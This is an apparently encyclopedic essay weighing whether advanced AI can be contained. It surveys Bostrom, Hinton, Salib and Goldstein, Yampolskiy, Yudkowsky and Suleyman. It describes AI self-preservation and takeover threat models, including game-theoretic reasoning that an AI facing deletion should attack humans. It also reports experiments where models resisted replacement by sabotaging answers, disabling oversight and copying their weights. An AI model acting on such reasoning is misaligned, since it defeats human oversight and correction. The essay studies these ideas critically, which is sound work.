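# Can advanced AI be contained? The argument that we can only work with it, and the reply that neglecting safety design is a choice

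## The 2015 exchange, and what it means to contain an AI

Containing an AI means keeping its effects within limits that people set, whatever its goals. Engineers already do this with ordinary software. A phone app, for example, can read only the files that its permissions cover. People disagree about whether anyone could do the same with an AI far more capable than its makers, and about what people should do if no one can. Much of that disagreement came up in a few sentences at a scientific meeting in London in 2015.

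In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that outthink people. On 22 May 2015 he spoke at a conference on machine learning at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of him in The New Yorker of 23 November, Bostrom first assured the audience that he was no Luddite and that it would be a tragedy if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. He then pressed them to consider the danger of building an AI without regard to its ethical design.

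A man in the audience said, "We can't control basic computer worms," which are programs that copy themselves between machines over a network without a user's help. He said future AI would be "a highly adaptive, emergent capability, and highly distributed," and that people would be able "to work with it—for it—not necessarily contain it."

Bostrom answered that he was "a little frustrated." People tended to fall into two camps, he said: "those, like yourself, who think it is probably hopeless," and those who think the problem "easy enough that it will be solved automatically." Both views carried "the implication that we don't have to make any effort now." These descriptions of the camps are Bostrom's, and people in either might well object to them. Khatchadourian does not name the man or report any reply, so any account of what the man meant is a reconstruction from three sentences.

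The attendee's "work with it" was close to the general tone of the event. Over 150 people from industry, academia, government and the media attended, according to the Royal Society's web page about the day, *Machine learning* (2015). Bostrom spoke for about a quarter of an hour, between a talk on medical diagnosis and one on the internet of things, judging by the running times in *Socioeconomic impacts of machine learning* (2016), a listing of the session's video. In *The end* (2015), the columnist Wendy Grossman described the mood as generally optimistic and wrote that Bostrom was the only speaker who seemed worried that advanced AIs might prefer to run things to suit themselves. She liked that the speakers talked more about partnering with AIs than about what AIs might do without people.

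The accounts disagree about whether Bostrom discussed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Khatchadourian writes that he avoided the subject, but the Royal Society reports that he described exactly that risk, and Grossman lists the end of humanity among the endings he raised. That two of the three accounts mention it suggests that the subject did come up, perhaps in muted form. Either way, he combined his warning with a call for research. The Royal Society's *Machine learning conference report*, from that December, records that he wanted a field of enquiry into the "control problem," with leading mathematicians and computer scientists from industry and academia working on it together.

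### What the objection claims

The objection combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is that worms are already beyond control. This is a claim about what has happened so far, and whether it is true depends a good deal on what counts as control.

The forecast describes AI as adaptive, distributed and emergent, and each property complicates a different safeguard. An adaptive system changes its behaviour when it meets an obstacle, so a barrier that stops it today may not stop it next week. A distributed system runs on many machines in many places, so switching off one of them won't stop it. "Emergent", in its usual technical sense, describes behaviour that arises from many interacting parts without anyone having planned it. If the attendee meant that, it was his most direct objection to the talk he had just heard, because nobody can take care over the ethical design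 of something that nobody designs. But he had few examples to point to in 2015. According to Khatchadourian, the state of the art shown that day included a program from the company DeepMind that had taught itself to play Atari games and was moving on to a driving simulator.

The conclusion that people will work with such an AI or for it depends on a further premise, that the AI is coming regardless. The attendee assumed this in passing when he spoke of the AI "that will happen." Otherwise, people could choose not to build it. Bostrom was badly placed to challenge the assumption because he shared it. In an interview the previous September, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he called the question of whether to stop building AIs somewhat idle. He saw no prospect of anyone stopping, because too many people in too many fields had reasons to keep making small advances.

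Working "with it" is also very different from working "for it". Nick Jennings, the computer scientist who spoke after Bostrom, gave an example of working with machines in disaster relief, which the Royal Society recorded. An unmanned aircraft flies over an area and alerts people to anything important, and the people decide how to respond. They stay in charge throughout, whereas someone who works for an AI does not. The dashes in Khatchadourian's transcription leave it unclear whether the attendee was adding "for it" or correcting himself.

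### Superintelligence, and two ways to make it safe

Bostrom's own worry was about superintelligence, which *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." Those fields include dealing with people and showing good judgment, as well as creative work in science. The paper left open whether a superintelligence would have experiences and whether it would run on one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. It excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many other things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

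So a superintelligence could be distributed, as the attendee predicted. But a swarm of middling programs that together did things nobody had planned would not meet the definition, however hard it was to stop, so the two men may have been picturing different things.

Bostrom had laid out his approach to the problem in October 2011, while answering questions from the Oxford Transhumanists. He argued that humans dominate larger animals because of their brains, which may differ from other animals' brains by only a few tweaks. A system that surpassed people by a similar margin might gain a similar advantage in power. He divided the ways of preventing harm into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants so that it would choose to do no harm even if it had the power.

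The most obvious form of capability control is to lock the AI in a box, with little or no means of acting on the outside world. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's 2014 book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), lists three more: giving the system incentives to behave well, stunting its abilities, and setting tripwires, which are tests that trigger a shutdown at signs of danger. One of the students in 2011 liked the box and suggested that an AI without hands would find it very hard to do anything. Bostrom replied that other people have hands. Even an AI that could only type slowly to a human gatekeeper might persuade the gatekeeper to act for it.

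His evidence was a series of role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI over text chat against people who were sure they would never let it out. Within a couple of hours, three of the five did. This is weak evidence, because there were only five games, a human played the AI, and both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the people who gave in. But it does suggest that a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor guide to whether they will keep an AI contained.

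Motivation selection also has problems, which Bostrom illustrated with an AI trained to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being pleasant and useful, so the training seems to have worked. Once it is clever enough, it may find that paralysing people's facial muscles produces smiles more reliably. It would be pursuing the same goal by new means. Its makers' tests would not have warned them, because they could test the AI only while it was weak.

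An AI with a mundane goal can also be dangerous. Even if it disliked no one, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reasons to keep people from switching it off, protect its goal from tampering and gather resources, since all of these lead to more paperclips. Bostrom told the students that no method he knew of, alone or combined with others, was yet fully convincing. Danaher reads the book as saying that people must put their chosen methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

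Most of what Bostrom called motivation selection is now called alignment, which means making a system's aims agree with what its makers or users intend, though usage varies. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. That emphasis weakens the idea, because the smile-seeking AI met its makers' standard for behaviour until it became dangerous.

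The meaning of "control" varies even more. In the same glossary it means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, whereas Bostrom's "control problem" covers both of his families of methods. Containment is a form of capability control, since it is meant to work whatever the system's goals are. "Safety design" covers all of these. It means all the deliberate choices people make about a system's aims, permissions and oversight to prevent harm.

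In these terms, the two men at the Royal Society were partly addressing different questions. Bostrom had asked for care over an AI's ethical design, which largely concerns its aims. The attendee replied that people might not be able to contain it, which concerns its capabilities, and Bostrom had already conceded much of that. In the 2014 interview, he asked where anyone would find the off-switch to the entire Internet, which has no will or plans. He added that a superintelligence at large could foresee attempts to switch it off and take precautions.

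### Three meanings of "contain"

Someone who says that advanced AI can't be contained may mean any of three kinds of containment, and it is possible to succeed at one and fail at another. Confinement is running a system so that it can affect the outside only through channels people have chosen, as with Bostrom's box. Recall is stopping or removing a system after it has been released or has spread. Non-proliferation is preventing other people from acquiring a technology or building their own.

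The attendee's remark that "we can't control basic computer worms" was fair about recalling a worm that has spread but wrong about confining one, and the attendee did not distinguish the two. Conficker, the attendee's own example, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers within weeks, according to Grove Atlantic, which published Mark Bowden's book about it. A group of security experts, many of them volunteers, fought it with some unexpected successes, but a year and a half later The Week's *The last word* still said "The worm is winning." Nobody could call the worm back. Yet an analyst could confine a copy by running it on a computer with no connection to anything and wiping the disk afterwards.

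Recall can also succeed where non-proliferation fails. A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can withdraw it by shutting them down, as long as no copy exists elsewhere, but this doesn't affect anyone else's model. Some developers publish open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which anyone can then freely download, run and modify. A developer that regrets doing so can delete the file from its own site but not the copies others have made. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. With a lag that short, even a company with full control of its own model could expect the public to have a roughly comparable one within a year.

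Non-proliferation does not guarantee confinement. Even if one laboratory alone knew how to build a superintelligence, kept the method secret and ran only one system, its staff would still have to resist whatever that system typed to them, so Bostrom's argument about persuasion would apply. A single escape might be permanent, because people would have to outwit the system to recapture it.

### Four positions

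The attendee argues that advanced AI will arrive, that people probably won't be able to contain it, and that it is sensible to learn to work with it. Geoffrey Hinton, the day's keynote speaker, also counted himself among those without hope, though he expected political systems to misuse AI.

Others also doubt that such a system can be contained, and conclude that nobody should build one, at least until its makers can show that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has announced a statement against unsafe superintelligence that AI researchers, faith leaders and business figures support.

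The automatic camp expects developers to solve the problem through ordinary engineering, by finding and fixing faults in AI systems as they do in other products.

A year after the meeting, Thornhill reported in the Financial Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2016) that Bostrom himself thought the problem might be difficult but could be solved, provided people started early enough and brought enough mathematical talent to it.

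## The case for working with AI that cannot be contained

The man who told Bostrom that people would work with advanced AI gave almost no argument for it. Other people have since supplied one. Their versions differ a good deal, but the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A less intelligent party cannot hold a more intelligent one for long.
2. Trying to hold it wastes effort, or provokes a conflict that might not otherwise have happened.
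3. Peaceful dealings can serve both sides.
4. So people should prepare to cooperate with advanced AI instead of trying to contain it.

The conclusion also depends on the attendee's assumption that such an AI will be built regardless. Without that assumption, the first premise could equally support refusing to build one, which is what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes.

### Hinton's mothers and babies

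The hopelessness that Geoffrey Hinton admitted to in 2015 was mostly about governments using AI "to terrorize people," as Khatchadourian reports. That worry would apply equally to an AI that obeyed every order. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070, but he believed that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring," he said, but less intelligent things otherwise have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

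By 2023 he thought the problem was much closer. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview with Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, he said he had only recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as people. One reason was how they share knowledge. Ten thousand copies of a neural network can each train on different data, and each can pass on what it learns by sending the others the changes to make to their connection strengths. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring.

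He expected conflict because getting more control helps with almost any goal, as Bostrom's paperclip example illustrates. Like Bostrom, he doubted that isolating an AI would help, since it could talk people into acting for it. He thought it reasonable to say that the world would be better off without the technology, but competition between nations meant nobody would stop it. When asked what people should do, he said, "I have no advice." He could only suggest that clever young people think about whether anyone could prevent an AI from ever wanting to take over.

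Two years later, at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one. In 2015 he had mentioned that case only as an exception. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued that trying to keep the machines permanently subservient won't work.

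Hinton was still making the case in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, whose columnist objects that the idea is sexist. He has also described a choice between AI mothers and AI assistants, saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother."

The comparison with families gives only limited support to the claim about intelligence, because parents have other advantages over small children. They are bigger, and they have money and the law on their side, so they could control even a toddler who argued better than they did. Prisons hold plenty of people who are cleverer than their guards. When the gap in intelligence is modest, then, the less intelligent side can often contain the other if it has walls and greater numbers. Hinton is worried about a much larger gap, for which the nearest precedent is how people treat other animals. That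 precedent favours his view, but it is only one case, and animals had no part in designing people, whereas people do design AI.

### Sutton, and civilization as a superintelligence

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, is less worried about losing control. In a 2023 talk and a 2025 interview, he argued for cooperation over central control and said he expected AI to succeed humanity. According to Khatchadourian's profile, by 2015 he already saw a one-in-four chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a one-in-ten chance that it never would.

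If AI is going to inherit the world, cooperation may only make the handover peaceful. That might satisfy someone who regards AIs as humanity's heirs, but it gives no assurance to someone who wants people to stay in charge, or just to survive. A handover could also be likely without being desirable.

A different defence of cooperation starts from the idea that people already live alongside things more intelligent than themselves. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann from the Foresight Institute in California, describes civilization as a superintelligence, a network of people, institutions and programs that make requests of one another. Most of these dealings are voluntary. People join in only if they expect to benefit, so the dealings tend, imperfectly, to make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

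On this view, civilization is safe partly because it has no overall goal. Peterson and her co-authors compare Bostrom's search for the right goal for a single AI to the old search for the perfect ruler. Political philosophers eventually gave up that search and asked instead whether there had to be a single ruler. Peterson and her co-authors would prefer many AIs working for many different people, with none able to dominate. They take the United States Constitution as a model because its framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing an ideal government.

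The main evidence for this case is that civilization has so far survived corporations and nation states, which its proponents count as superintelligences. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies, but it matters more here that companies and states, unlike AI, are made of people. A company that set out to destroy humanity would have to persuade its own staff to help. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not need to persuade anyone, so our survival alongside companies is weak evidence that we would survive such an AI.

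A sudden advance in AI would also be a problem, because a single AI that got far ahead would have no equals to check it. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that AI is more likely to surpass people suddenly than gradually. They answer that anyone who could give such an AI the right goal could also prevent it from taking over, and should use that ability to spread AI widely instead. This is a fair reply to Bostrom, but it assumes that people can control the first such AI, which people who think containment is hopeless deny.

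### Why each side attacks first

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, make the most detailed case for cooperation in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They use game theory to argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They accept that banning dangerous AI might be wise if it were feasible, but they see many obstacles to a ban and ask what to do if such systems arrive anyway.

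The AI in their model has goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and is roughly as capable as humans, though it could be well above or below that level. The AI and humanity each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first and humanity's second. The numbers are arbitrary except for how they compare.

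| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by failing to fight. The AI should therefore attack whatever it expects humans to do, and humans, who face the same payoffs, should attack too. Each side then gets 1,000, though each would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

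The payoffs are based on a few assumptions. A successful attacker gets the resources that the loser would have consumed. Fighting destroys some of what there is to win, and destroys more when both sides attack. Attacking is also better than having to defend.

Salib and Goldstein think that present law pushes people and AIs into this game. An AI is its maker's property, and a company would gain by replacing an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The first AI cannot achieve its goal once it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Since the authorities would help the owner, the AI has a reason to disable them too. A limited attack is dangerous for either side because the loser might recover and strike back. Threatening punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because punishment could not leave it worse off.

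They also cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that developers planned to replace them with systems that had different goals. In some runs, the models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or copied what appeared to be their own parameters to another server. These results show that models can resist replacement. They are weaker evidence that models would do so unprompted, because in the experiments by Alexander Meinke and colleagues the resistance served objectives that came from the test itself.

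In the model, a law against deleting AIs can remove the AI's reason to fight. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them, but under the law the AI gets 1,500 when it obeys and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by ignoring it, which would get them 3,000.

But this peace is fragile. If the spoils of a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could satisfy both sides, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience and humans would still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. The AI also has little reason to trust the law, because its owners would lose something with every concession and so have a standing motive to repeal the law.

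### How contracts change the game

Humans and AI could not rely on a peace treaty either. If one side broke it by destroying the other, the victims could not sue, and there might be no court to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead propose smaller bargains. For example, humans might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes in return for designing a vaccine.

Even a small sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a buyer and a seller have 1 each if they don't trade and 3 each if they trade honestly. But a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does the same to the buyer. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. A contract that courts will enforce removes the temptation. If one side cheats, the court makes the cheater pay, and after the costs of litigation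 each side has 2. Both keep their word because an honest trade leaves them with 3.

For this to work, an AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue over deliberate harm as well, because otherwise the people it bargains with could threaten to destroy it.

A single trade is worth only 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has made 5,001. The longer game then looks like this, again with the AI's payoff first:

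| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Contracts improve the situation, because an AI that expects humans to trade now does better by trading too. But an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation becomes "the dominant strategy," but by the usual definition it does not, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does. Contracts turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace is the best outcome for both sides but each has to trust the other to choose it.

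The more trade is worth, the less each side has to trust the other. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. At 5,001, the side would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure. The law can supply some of this trust. Salib and Goldstein argue that even where the law cannot bind anyone, it can give both sides an obvious arrangement to settle on.

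Their calculation also assumes patience, since it counts a trade in the distant future as worth just as much as one today. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if future trades lose value slowly enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, then trading forever is worth 3/*d*. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, trading forever is worth only 3,000, and no number of extra trades makes up the difference. The same arithmetic applies if *d* is the chance, at each trade, that the relationship is about to end. The 3 and the 5,000 are only illustrative, so this does not show that trade would fail, but it does show that peace needs both sides to expect a long and valuable future together.

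The model also keeps the spoils of an attack fixed at 5,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides astronomically rich, but then there would be much more to steal. If the AI also grew stronger as it grew richer, humans would have a reason to attack early, while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein raise this danger as one of their objections to a law that only forbids deletion, and they note that fear of a rising power arguably helped cause the First World War. They argue that trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. But the balance of power can shift even when both sides gain, and a country that fears its neighbour often cares more about that balance than about its own gains.

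Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Saumitra Jha found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised trial, he and Moses Shayo gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and these people became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. All of this evidence concerns people who could hurt each other and needed many of the same things, so it is weaker evidence about a party that did not need the other.

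### When bargaining protects the weaker side

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI has two reasons not to attack humans. It might lose or suffer badly in the fight, and it would lose a trading partner. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a much more powerful AI might have neither reason. They set aside "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity, as too strong for the law to do much about. But they think even a superintelligence might not belong in that category if it still had a use for people.

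Salib and Goldstein's argument is an awkward fit for someone who thinks containment is hopeless, because it works best when humans might still win a fight, which is also when they have some prospect of containing the AI. If containment is hopeless, the threat of retaliation mostly disappears and people have to rely on being useful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest one way to keep a threat in reserve, an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI values if it took over. But the system would have to withstand a very capable AI's attempts to disarm it, which brings back much of the containment problem.

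Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful to an AI that did everything better than they did, because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, so that it could use its computing power to find primes.

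Whether this protects people depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can pay people in food and electricity and keep the chips for itself. If it is short of energy, people compete with it, since they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark." An AI that solved its chip shortage by making more chips might soon run short of energy, since chips run on electricity.

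Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living, either. Two parties can both gain from trade even if the weaker one earns too little to cover food and housing. Betty can live on $300 an hour. But if Alice could make a machine that did her taxes for a cent, Betty would have to charge less than a cent to keep the work, and she would need another source of income.

Salib and Goldstein give other reasons to think human work will keep some value. People may stay better than machines at an odd mix of jobs for longer than anyone expects, since AIs still fail at some surprising tasks and robots may be clumsy at delicate work. AIs trained on human writing might also prefer that people do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. These advantages need not be permanent, but together they might keep human work valuable for longer.

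Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect human skills to have little or no economic value once AI fully surpasses people, so they want to give people capital instead. They borrow the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. A trust would release most of each share gradually, because few people have experience managing assets such as asteroids. The economy would be growing so fast that even a modest holding could support its owner.

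This would give people something to sell, but an owner also needs someone to enforce the claim. Salib and Goldstein explain why AIs would need legal protection from people with the example of Portugal, where inquisitors went after the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could extort money from them by threatening them with the Inquisition. The example applies at least as well to people who own valuable things in a world where AIs are stronger, because the owners' wealth might only make them more attractive targets.

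The courts have the same weakness. People would run them at first, and an AI with property to lose would have good reason to obey them. Salib and Goldstein count this as a major advantage of their scheme, because fines and other penalties could then deter an AI from violence or fraud as they deter a company. But they also acknowledge that no contract can credibly stop one side from capturing the courts. An AI strong enough to do that would keep its contracts only while they suited it.

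The AI's goals would also have to allow for a deal. The AI that looks for primes always has more to find, so its time stays valuable enough for it to hire people, but it would also always have a use for the land and electricity that people need. An AI with a modest goal would have less reason to attack people, but also less reason to trade with them. Some goals rule out a deal altogether. If an AI's goal was that no one should ever be able to switch it off, the existence of capable people would stand in its way, and nothing they sold it would make up for that.

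### The effort that cooperation needs

Hinton's proposal avoids some of these difficulties. A mother looks after her baby without expecting anything in trade, and most mothers do so without needing the threat of legal action. If an AI cared about people in that way, they would be safe even when they had nothing to offer it and couldn't fight back.

But somebody would have to make the AI care about people. Evolution made mothers care for their babies, and Hinton is asking AI developers to do the equivalent for a mind that may be very unlike a mammal's. In Bostrom's terms, this is motivation selection. Hinton has given up on people remaining in command of AI, but he still wants them to decide what kind of AI they will live under. According to Entrepreneur, he said that he did not know how to make AI care about people technically, but that researchers had to work on it.

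The makers of an AI mother would also have to get its instincts nearly right the first time. If people can't fire an AI mother, they can't replace one whose idea of care turns out to be slightly wrong, such as one that keeps her children safe by never letting them leave the house. Hinton argues that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their instincts because they wouldn't want people to die. That is reassuring if the instincts are good, but an AI with bad instincts might be just as unwilling to change them. Tests on a weak version might not reveal whether its instincts were good, as with Bostrom's smile-seeking AI.

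The other forms of cooperation also need work in advance. Contract rights for AIs would require legislation, courts willing to rule against AI companies, and a way to decide which program or group of copies counts as a party to a contract. Salib and Goldstein leave that last question open. They want this work to begin before the kind of AIs they describe arrive.

Peterson and her colleagues would go further and rebuild much of the world's software, because an AI can take part in voluntary exchange only if it cannot break into everyone else's computers. They say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. But few companies want to pay for them, and they estimate that a security measure that costs even 3 per cent more than an insecure alternative is very unlikely to catch on.

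## The case for not building what cannot be contained

People who would refuse to build a superintelligence are as pessimistic about containing one as the man at the Royal Society, but they don't share his assumption that one is coming regardless. If a town knows its fire brigade could never put out a fire at a proposed chemical plant, it can refuse permission for the plant. It has to plan for living beside the plant only if it has no say in whether the plant is built.

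### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) criticizes safety researchers for assuming that they can solve the control problem, though nobody has proved that a solution exists. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He is not concerned about a program that only plays noughts and crosses, because its makers can check all of its code.

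He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

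Yampolskiy rejects explicit control because literal obedience can be dangerous and because people sometimes give contradictory or malicious orders. He also offers a proof in which someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. We learn very little about safety from this proof, because the order makes no sense and a self-driving car that ignored it or asked what the passenger meant would put nobody in danger.

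Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is stronger. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together." Yampolskiy replies that people who had changed that much would be a different group with different values. The AI would serve them, and people alive today would be neither in control nor safe. He grants that people could lose control without going extinct. Hinton's AI mother would be an example of delegated control, and Hinton accepts that people could not dismiss her.

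Implicit and aligned control fall between these extremes. Yampolskiy thinks each gives up some safety for control, or some control for safety, so that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both." His own example doesn't fit this well, because the car that drives to a rest stop is both safer than the one that halts on the motorway and closer to what the passenger wanted. The conflict might appear only when the AI is so far ahead of people that they can't tell whether it has understood them, which is the situation that worries him.

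He gives other reasons to think people could not control such a system. Anything able to control it would have to be at least as intelligent, and would then need a controller of its own. He also collects impossibility results from other fields, including proofs that no single program can answer certain questions about every other program.

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can have both safety and control with complete certainty. That is a very high standard, and bridges don't meet it either. He answers that partial safety is not good enough when the survival of humanity is at stake. His answer is more persuasive if people have to keep control forever, because a small yearly risk adds up. With a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, they would be more likely than not to lose it within 69 years. But we can't tell from an argument against certainty whether the yearly chance is 1 per cent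 or one in a billion, and the decision whether to build the AI depends heavily on which it is.

Yampolskiy is less absolute on policy. He wants researchers to investigate collections of powerful but narrow AIs as an alternative to a single all-powerful one. These may not solve his problem, since he says they might act as a general intelligence in combination, and elsewhere in the paper that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. He also says governments should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI, and that people should be able to undo whatever they decide.

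Yampolskiy also tells safety researchers not to use his results as an excuse to give up. Mathematicians kept working after Kurt Gödel proved that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved within a given system, and Yampolskiy thinks people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that partial safety is worthless. He believes control is impossible but still wants more work on safety, so he is in Bostrom's hopeless camp without drawing the conclusion that Bostrom attributes to it.

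### Refusing for now and refusing for good

Yudkowsky also wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but he does not think the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that if researchers had 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would feel "very relaxed" about their chances. He fears they will not have that much time or be able to fail without penalty.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers grow modern AIs more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue once it is much more capable. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out calories, only for people to invent sweeteners that have none.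 A superintelligence whose goals had similarly drifted could harm everyone in pursuing them, and its makers would not get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to halt the work, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips.

Unlike evolution, which could not foresee sweeteners, developers can look for such failures and retrain a system that shows them. This helps less if the failures appear only once the system is too capable to correct, as with Bostrom's smile-seeking AI.

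Malo Bourgon, who runs the same institute, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point if people could properly steer it. His reason was that most of the largest improvements in human welfare have come from applying intelligence to problems.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop superintelligence safely and controllably. Hinton signed it, although two years earlier he had thought that competition between nations meant nobody would stop. If Yampolskiy is right, scientists will never have good grounds for that consensus, and the prohibition would be permanent. If Yudkowsky is right,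 it could end when researchers solve the problem, so supporters of the prohibition should also want to pay for the research.

### Suleyman's order of priorities

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI, makes a narrower version of this case. In January 2026 he complained that people treat containment and alignment as interchangeable, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* (2026). He thinks containment has to come first, because alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely."

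A practical reason for this order is that engineers can attack a barrier to find out whether it holds, but they have no equally direct way to test an AI's values. Bostrom and Yampolskiy are less confident in barriers. Yampolskiy writes that researchers generally regard limits on a superintelligence's capabilities as temporary at best. Once those limits failed, people's only protection would be the AI's values.

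If containment must come first, and nobody can contain a general superintelligence, then nobody should build one. Suleyman comes close to saying this. On a podcast, he described a system that could improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control. He said it would be very difficult to contain or align, and called it "the anti-goal."

Suleyman would rather build what he calls "Humanist Superintelligence", which would solve particular problems in fields such as medicine. His example is a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult diagnostic cases, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent. His proposal is close to Yampolskiy's for narrow AIs. But Microsoft hired Suleyman to build commercial products that can rival the industry's best, and since October 2025 its agreement with OpenAI has allowed it to pursue artificial general intelligence,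 or AGI, on its own. Suleyman treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, so Microsoft would have to decide where to stop.

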